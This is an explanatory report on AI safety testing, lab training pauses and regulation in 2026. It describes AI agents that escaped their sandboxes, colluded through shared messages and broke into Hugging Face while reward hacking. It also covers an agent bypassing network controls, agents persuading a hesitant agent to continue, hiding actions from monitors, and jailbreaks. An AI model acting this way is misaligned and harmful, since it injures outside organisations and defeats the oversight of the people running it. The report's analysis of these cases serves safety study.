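AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get, which gives society time to prepare. A safeguard that holds for seven hours could contribute to that delay, but only if other equally capable models also have one.

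### Why safety scores can mislead

Developers often report safety as a benchmark score, which can rise even if nobody has worked on safety. For example, a benchmark might ask medical questions and count each wrong answer as a possible harm to a patient. A model that knows more medicine will score higher, and its developer could present this as progress in safety.

Ren and colleagues (2024) call this "safetywashing", in a paper of the same name, and devised a way to detect it:

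1. They collected many models' scores on ordinary tests of ability.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model. They used the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the differences between the models.
3. They calculated how closely the models' scores on each safety benchmark followed their capability scores.

Scores on many of the safety benchmarks largely tracked models' general ability. If the correlation were 0.9, for example, differences in general ability would account for 81% of the variation in safety scores (0.9 squared). An improvement that a developer reported on such a benchmark would mostly reflect an increase in its model's general ability.

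Those benchmarks still have some use, because a patient who gets the right answer is safer whatever the reason for the improvement. But if the score would have risen anyway as models became more capable, it is poor evidence that the developer's safety work achieved anything, and it may hide a lack of progress on problems that greater capability doesn't solve.

Resistance to attack seems to be one of those problems. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

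Better results against attackers are therefore more convincing evidence of safety work than better results on a benchmark that tracks ability. Customers can't expect an upgrade to a more capable model to bring stronger safeguards. An upgrade can even help attackers. If the new model understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring program doesn't, an attacker can use that language or code to get requests past the monitor.

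AISI's analysis uses one test of ability and one competition, so the relationship could differ with other tests or competitions. As with defences against prompt injection, a good score against known attacks is weak evidence that a safeguard will stop new ones.

### What outsiders can check

The GAO and AISI gained access in different ways, each with its own weaknesses. The GAO used accounts that any customer could buy, so no company could refuse the test or prepare for it. Its results describe the products as the public used them in spring 2026. But the investigators couldn't see how the safeguards worked, so they couldn't explain the missing chat histories.

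AISI works with the companies and can often test a model before release, when there is still time to fix what it finds. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A company that expected a bad result could decline to take part, and the public might never learn why.

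Governments can also obstruct safety testing. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In a letter published in September 2026, AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, later said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't list them all.

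Testing can also be dangerous. During an AISI cyber evaluation, AI agents with internet access acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after reporting the incident in August. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access and adding real-time monitoring. Outside testers therefore need good security of their own, and building it may delay evidence about new models.

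Even a recent test by outsiders may not measure safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, measures how well those models can break into a realistic company network. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do and how much harm the safeguards have to prevent, but not whether a member of the public could get the same help from ChatGPT.

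Customers can learn little from these tests about which product to choose. The GAO doesn't reveal in its letters which platform did what, and AISI doesn't name the two systems it compared. Both have good reasons for caution, since a public list of the weakest chatbots would also help attackers. But a company that spends heavily on safeguards can't easily use them to win customers if outsiders won't say whose safeguards are better. The testers could publish each company's results after giving it a few months to fix the problems, as security researchers often do with flaws in ordinary software.

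## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: restricted releases and paused training

Safeguards like those the GAO defeated matter less if a developer limits who can use a dangerous model. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted access to models that were unusually good at hacking. They also paused some of their research after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

### Restricting a model before anyone misuses it

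In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group instead of the general public. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help attackers as much as defenders. If defenders get it first, they may be able to fix the flaws before attackers have a similar tool.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra differently, by making the public version refuse advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for models that could attack well-defended systems without instructions on how to do it. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, in a statement quoted by a report on U.S. Rep. Ted Lieu's website. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the level, and began releasing the model two days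 later.

An attacker who wanted to use Mythos Preview had to get access through someone in the limited group, while one who wants to misuse Astra can sign up and try to get past its safeguards. AISI took about six hours to get past the safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Restricting who can use a model is therefore probably safer than restricting what it can do, but it also denies the model to many people who would use it to fix their own software.

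Both restrictions lose much of their value once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Open-weight models matter most because their developers can't restrict them after release. If open-weight models trail the best ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, the head start that began in April ended between August and November. Astra's would end between January and April 2027. OpenAI wrote in August that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have abilities comparable to its own.

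A head start helps only if fixes reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws, which often didn't happen in Nappa and colleagues' study of Windows flaws. Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, is a more recent example. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the root cause of a serious flaw was corrected in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it affected security. But nobody released a new version at the time, so people using released versions remained exposed until OpenAI's agents found the flaw months later.

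### Did attacks rise when the head start ran out?

In November 2026 Reuters surveyed 16 technology, insurance and security companies in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that most of them saw attacks rise by 30% to 100% in October. On 29 October, Sygnia, an Israeli security firm, turned away as many companies seeking help as in the first half of the year. At Wiz, a security company owned by Google, requests for investigations tripled.

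Other firms saw less change. Sophos and Huntress had about as many cases as a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. Rapid7 counted 41% more attacks but no more critical incidents than before, so attempts may have risen much more than serious break-ins did.

LB.ua blames publicly available AI agents, and October falls within the period when the head start from April would have run out. But the survey can't establish the cause. Some companies compared October with the previous year and others with earlier months of 2026, and they counted different things. Requests for help can also rise because people are worried. On 21 October, European governments took some websites offline after researchers used AI to find hidden flaws in PHP, a common programming language for websites. A company that heard the news might have called a security firm without having been attacked.

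To test this explanation, investigators would need to record which tools attackers used and compare the same measure over many months. If attacks by criminals who used no AI rose just as much, the end of the head start would explain little of the increase.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which they had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer.

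Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. The agents found flaws in a service that supplied software to the sandboxes, and used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face, where they used login details that its users had exposed publicly and exploited further flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

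METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The shared messages let one agent continue where another had stopped, which made the group more capable than any agent alone.

OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by a route its developer didn't intend. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

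Most of the agents already had the answer. They had read online that ExploitGym also checks whether an agent found the answer by the intended method, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, and the attack didn't raise the agents' scores.

A few agents declined to take part, describing the attack as unethical in their written reasoning. Another noted in its reasoning that the attack went beyond its task, but continued after a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. A model's ability to recognise that an action is wrong is therefore weak protection when other agents can persuade it to continue.

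### The warnings before the attack

The dates below come from the same post and from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the affected service offline after an outage |
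| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

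OpenAI's security team noticed the activity eight days after the break-in began, through an alert about OpenAI's own systems. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly without knowing who was responsible. An earlier alert, on 27 June, came two weeks before the break-in. Staff had linked it to agents that were exchanging messages during an ExploitGym test, so stopping the test then might have prevented the attack.

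The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were. They removed some login details and blocked the known flaws without understanding how the agents were using those flaws, but the agents found another one within a day of the restart.

OpenAI also turned off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do in the test. This is a normal way to measure ability, and AISI did the same when it tested Astra. But OpenAI also left out the monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, even though it already used them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents.

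According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. These results suggest that the public products were much safer than the models in the test. But OpenAI ran these checks itself after studying the incident, and a monitor that detects a known attack may still miss a new one.

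Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that the ease of the escape is worrying in itself, and that turning the safeguards back on might not have been enough, because AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, one of the models involved. But a jailbreak is something a person does to a model, so AISI's finding doesn't show that GPT-5.6 would have attacked Hugging Face by itself with its safeguards on.

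The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. No customer had adopted it, so a slower launch would not have protected Hugging Face. Surveys of AI use can't measure this kind of risk, which depends on how a developer runs its tests.

### How long each slowdown lasted

OpenAI had paused one model before it understood the July attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI stopped staff from using the model, added new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The post's summary gives no timeline for these steps.

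The Hugging Face incident led to larger pauses. OpenAI first stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause covered the latest models intended for release.

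Anthropic had a similar problem. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

The last slowdown was reported in late September, when Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

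| Slowdown | Apparent trigger | What stopped | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After the incident in July | By 18 August | 14 |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | The same | One reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August | At least 10 |
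| OpenAI's September pause | An agent reached the internet | Training, tests and internal use of the most capable models with tools | 20 September | 1 October | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Public release | Reported 28 September | Not announced | Unknown |
| Anthropic's pauses | Breaches during tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Before 31 August | Not announced | "Several weeks" for training |

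*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates OpenAI's first training pause to July. News reports often place it in August because OpenAI announced it on August 18, but that post describes the two-week pause as already over. The exact dates are not public.

OpenAI had at least some frontier training on hold for at least 35 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October (the sum of the first three rows). Most of the pauses were partial. During the hold on the largest run, for example, OpenAI continued smaller training runs to check how its models behaved.

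### When the September pause began

In the September incident, an agent on a training task had to use a stored copy of the web to find information about a person. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot.

Reports give different dates for the start of OpenAI's training pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, while IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* gives 20 September and attributes the date to OpenAI's incident report. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a later OpenAI post as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also puts the start at 20 September. NDTV's date is probably a typo that left out the zero.

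The full pause may have been shorter than 11 days. OpenAI's incident report says the company stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training, tests and tool use for its most capable models. Condon writes that the decision to halt development came hours after another OpenAI disclosure on Friday 25 September. If the wider pause began that day, it lasted six days.

That other disclosure concerned agents that acted unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

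TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report links the pause to the escape on 20 September, which was separate from the incident involving government websites. The two announcements came close together, however, and publicity could still have affected the timing. Five days passed between the escape and the wider pause. OpenAI may have needed that time to understand the problem, or it may have acted when it expected criticism.

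### Sales continued during the pauses

Customers kept access to OpenAI's products during all of its pauses in training. Fortune (2026) reported in August that work on customer-facing products had continued, and OpenAI's October post refers to resuming "internal" use of its frontier models.

Reported revenue shows no sign of falling demand either. The Business Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at more than $40 billion on 13 August. On 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Growth of up to 75% in under seven weeks is hard to believe, so the reports may have used different measures, or the first figure may have been out of date. Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. These figures are too uncertain to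 show how fast sales grew, and even accurate figures couldn't show whether sales would have grown faster without the incidents.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably affected customers more than any pause in training, because it kept a planned product from them. It is also good evidence of a delay, since OpenAI was reportedly planning to release the model in a particular month before it changed its plans. However, customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and by 1 December AISI had published tests of a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The decision may therefore have delayed an upgrade by only a few months.

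Pauses in training could reduce adoption later if they delay future models. OpenAI says its security work caused great cost and delays to frontier research. It estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI still needs this extra computing after a pause ends, so the monitoring might slow it more in the long run than two weeks without training.

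### Calls for a slower pace

OpenAI emphasises its own incidents and tests when explaining its pauses, but it also faced outside pressure. Condon reports that lawmakers and technology experts wanted AI companies to slow down and build better protections, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slowdown.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment.

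The first step is the easiest for a company to take by itself because it doesn't require anyone to slow down. Outside evaluators would still be useful, since they might have asked, for example, why the July tests had no monitoring. Coordinating the pace is harder because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals.

OpenAI paused its own training while its competitors continued. It gave something up by doing so, which makes the pauses better evidence of its concern than an essay or a promise. Sceptics could reply that companies in the lead have an interest in a slower race because it would make it harder for others to catch up. That is a reason to examine the details of any agreement, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI paused when its competitors didn't.

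The US government did little to enforce a slower pace. President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information about AI dangers. But he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and he wanted it to stay ahead.

### Banks restrict their own agents

Some of OpenAI's potential customers became more cautious. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report based mainly on unnamed sources, describes how several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams after the Hugging Face incident to study how the models had escaped and to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems.

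The banks then limited what their agents can access and how long they can work. They also keep passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, so an agent can't alter the evidence of what it did. One source said the incident showed that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions.

Banks are also reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect a faulty agent. Shutting down an agent that processes loan applications halts those applications unless staff or another system can take over, so some banks are testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and checks for financial crime. Few respondents in ISACA's poll reported a tested way to shut down AI, so many other organisations probably lack this preparation.

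An unnamed source told Reuters that the incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest AI models. This is the most direct evidence that the incident reduced demand, but it is one person's account and includes no figure. Reuters also reported that all major US banks use AI agents. A bank could delay adopting the newest models and still expand its use of older ones.

Most of the measures in the report restrict how banks use agents rather than ban them. The share of US firms using AI barely changed that autumn, but the Census Bureau survey that measures it wouldn't detect such restrictions. Records of how many agents each bank runs and what those agents are allowed to do would be better evidence.

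The banks acted before any bank had been affected by such an incident, according to Business Standard. Some of the controls already existed, and the banks only tested, strengthened or extended them. The incident probably sped up work that security teams wanted to do anyway.

### Has anyone confirmed the repairs?

After the July incident, OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes, restricted internet access and required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. It began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are now expected to pause the activity.

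The September escape was an early test of these repairs, and some failed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic shutdown didn't work, and that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert. That is five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows, if the rule applied to that alert. But monitoring detected the escape and staff stopped the agent the same day, whereas in July agents had been active inside Hugging Face's systems for days before OpenAI investigated.

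OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. A penalty can make an action less likely in future, but it comes after the agent has acted, so OpenAI also needs network controls that work whatever the model tries to do.

During the September pause, OpenAI added a second layer of network blocking and limited web requests to approved sites. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and testing. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out.

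The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The test was more demanding than replaying the July attack because the agents could look for new routes. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses before restarting on 1 October.

The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A difficult route could still exist, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. The claim is believable, and more modest than a promise that agents can't escape. But OpenAI designed the defences, ran the attacks and judged the results, so the improvement is still only assumed.

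On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, they found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

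The weakness in monitoring matters because OpenAI's other claims depend on the monitors. If an agent can hide from them, a lack of alerts may mean that nothing happened or that the monitors missed something. METR and Redwood Research already know how the original exploit worked, so they could retest it on the repaired system and then look for a way around the repair.

By late October OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The number came from a broad review of past activity that OpenAI began after the July incident, so it isn't evidence that incidents were becoming more common. Many of the incidents may have been minor. OpenAI expects it will need to pause training again as new problems appear.

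## Laws and regulators: Italy's ChatGPT block, Grok and the delayed EU AI Act

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves when to pause in 2026. Governments can also force changes by ordering a company to stop offering a product, investigating after the product has harmed people, or passing a law for a whole industry. An order can work within days, while a law may take years but also applies to companies that no regulator has looked at yet.

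### Orders against a live service

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some users see the titles of other users' conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It first acted on 30 March, ten days after the breach, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. The Garante issued an emergency ban, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy.

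The Garante then set conditions for the service's return. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data to train its models, give a legal basis for doing so, and let people object. It also had to check users' ages and run an information campaign in the Italian media.

ChatGPT returned after about four weeks, once OpenAI had published more about its training data, added a form for objecting to the use of personal data, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. The order clearly caused the interruption, while the cause of most delays is harder to show. But the changes addressed privacy rights more than security, since a form for objecting to training doesn't prevent a fault that shows one user's chat titles to another.

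The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the ban. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* lists the alleged violations, which included failing to report the breach, training models without a legal basis, and never running the information campaign. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, and appealed.

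The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts. The court accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and didn't consider the others.

OpenAI's appeal succeeded on the question of who could judge the case. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no European base when the breach happened but later set one up in Ireland. PPC Land stresses that the court found Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, not that OpenAI was innocent. *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), by OpenAI's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, notes that the court also cancelled the new campaign. The emergency order changed the product within a month, but three years of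 further proceedings produced no penalty.

The United States issued a more drastic order in June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't immediately tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to CyberScoop, the company and the administration negotiated for 18 days before reaching an agreement.

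Five Democratic senators complained about the order in August. The administration had cited an undisclosed security concern. According to the senators, it later described that concern as a narrow jailbreak finding. If a narrow jailbreak is reason enough, the government could suspend almost any model, since AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), the senators accepted that the administration may have had real concerns but objected to opaque and unpredictable decisions. They asked for a framework set by law, so that companies and their customers would know the rules. Their criticism has some force, because a hospital or bank that depends on a model could lose access to it overnight without knowing why. But a public procedure would probably be slower, and the government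 may sometimes have good reasons to act before it can explain its decision.

### Grok's sexualised images

In January 2026, users used Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including children, and shared them on X, Elon Musk's social network. X first emphasised the users' responsibility. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

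Grok's maker, now called SpaceXAI, first limited image generation on X to paying users. This reduced the number of people who could make sexualised images, but anyone willing to pay could continue. The company then said that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. That rule dealt with the harm more directly, though it doesn't cover every sexualised image or the separate Grok app.

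Reuters tested Grok and found that it still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports this finding and further restrictions on the separate Grok service. UK users can no longer view, generate or share pornographic content there, and companion chatbots such as "Ani" can't have sexually explicit conversations. Reuters' finding shows that earlier safeguards failed. A test of the newer ones would need to include degrading but non-pornographic images, because a ban on pornography might miss them.

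Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By October, it had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. If Ofcom thinks it did, it must publish provisional findings to X and consider the company's response before making a final decision.

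The investigation examines how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X handled the reports. These questions are more about the platform's procedures than the model. A safeguard in Grok could prevent an image from being made, while a good reporting system helps remove it faster after someone has made and shared it.

Ofcom did get X to fix a related problem during the investigation. Ofcom found that accounts without age verification could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to restrict, and X changed its service to consistently restrict content labelled as pornography. Regulators can therefore get a product changed before an investigation ends, although this change protects children from seeing pornography and does not protect people whose photos are manipulated.

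As part of Ofcom's separate work on hate and terror content, X promised in May to review reports of such content within 24 hours on average. Its first figures met that target, but the target measures only speed, so a platform could meet it and still make wrong decisions. Ofcom still has concerns about how effectively X removes illegal content.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties in advance to prevent harm. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit and policing, or as a safety component in products such as machinery.

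Suppose Alice applies for a job in Spain, and the employer uses a program to rank applicants. The company that developed the program has to do the following:

1. **Manage the risks** throughout the program's life, including foreseeable misuse.
2. **Check the training data** for errors and biases that could harm applicants.
3. **Keep technical documents and automatic logs**, so that someone can later investigate a decision.
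4. **Explain the program's limits** to the employer and make human oversight possible.
5. **Make it accurate and secure**, including against attacks that manipulate the model or its data.

Under the EU AI Act, the employer must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the program and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act goes further on security than the US rules for federal agencies' high-impact AI, which don't require anyone to test a system by attacking it. But for most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring, the developer can assess its own compliance. If the developer said the program met the Act's requirements, any improvement would be assumed unless a regulator or someone else had tested the program.

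Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document each model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires developers to run tests that include adversarial attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot approves of this emphasis on continuous monitoring over a single emergency switch.

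The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand information, test a model, require changes and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Why Europe delayed the high-risk rules

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the package took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline it moved.

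| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The main practical argument for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security, for example, and a standard would specify which tests the developer of Alice's hiring program should run. Without one, a company might pay to comply with its own interpretation, then pay again if the official standard turned out to be different. Supporters also argued that compliance costs would put European companies at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors.

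Critics, including digital rights groups, replied that people affected by these systems would go without protection for longer. Companies can keep logs and arrange human oversight without waiting for a standard. The delay also rewards developers that did little to prepare over those that already paid to meet the original schedule.

The delay could affect some job applicants for much longer than 16 months, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties begin, unless the developer later makes significant changes to the design. If the hiring program went on sale in 2027, it would have been covered under the original schedule but may now escape the rules for as long as its design stays much the same. Companies update AI products often, so many systems may lose the exemption, but each company has a reason to describe its updates as minor.

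The case for some delay is reasonable, because vague duties can produce paperwork without making a system safer. That case would have been stronger if the EU had kept the original date for simple measures such as logging and postponed only the duties that depend on technical standards.

The Omnibus also added a prohibition that, according to the National Law Review, covers AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. It applies from 2 December 2026, about four months after the Omnibus took effect and eleven months after the Grok images appeared. Legislators apparently found it easier to act quickly against one widely condemned use of AI than to regulate its use in hiring, credit and policing all at once.

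### The US accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

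The external auditors could still be useful if they test safeguards themselves and publish what they find. An auditor who only confirms that a company has a committee and a written policy would add little. The company also takes part voluntarily, so it could withdraw if the audits became embarrassing.

The administration has taken a similar approach to new models. In the transcript *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Representative Andy Ogles describes an executive order that Trump signed in June. It directs officials to develop classified tests of AI's hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to models. Two months later, Senator Mark Warner and colleagues complained that basic questions about the arrangement remained unanswered (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner,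 Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

Trump has resisted general limits on AI. Axios reported in September that he considered a strong, smart president the only guardrail AI needs. But in June, an order from his administration had made Anthropic disable two models. The administration seems to prefer deciding case by case, which gives it flexibility but makes its decisions hard to predict.

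States have passed more general rules. California's law on frontier models, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers can be fined for making materially false statements about whether they follow the plan, but the law lets them decide most of what the plan contains.

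Illinois's rules on AI in employment also took effect on 1 January 2026. Employers must tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and must not use it in ways that discriminate. New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. WXXI News reports that these developers had to start registering in November 2026.

On 18 November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned in a letter to Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's AI task force, that AI-enabled cyber threats were outpacing the country's defences. They cited the PHP flaws, disruption to banking services by rogue AI, and data breaches at Japanese companies. These incidents justify concern but don't show that defences are falling further behind. The senators asked for security standards for agents and faster deployment of defensive AI, which would itself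 increase AI adoption.

### Britain's plans for AI agents

The UK government first responded to the summer's incidents with promises. In October, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that the announcement created no new regulatory power, timetable or duty for developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* also quotes her concern that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, not to AI companies.

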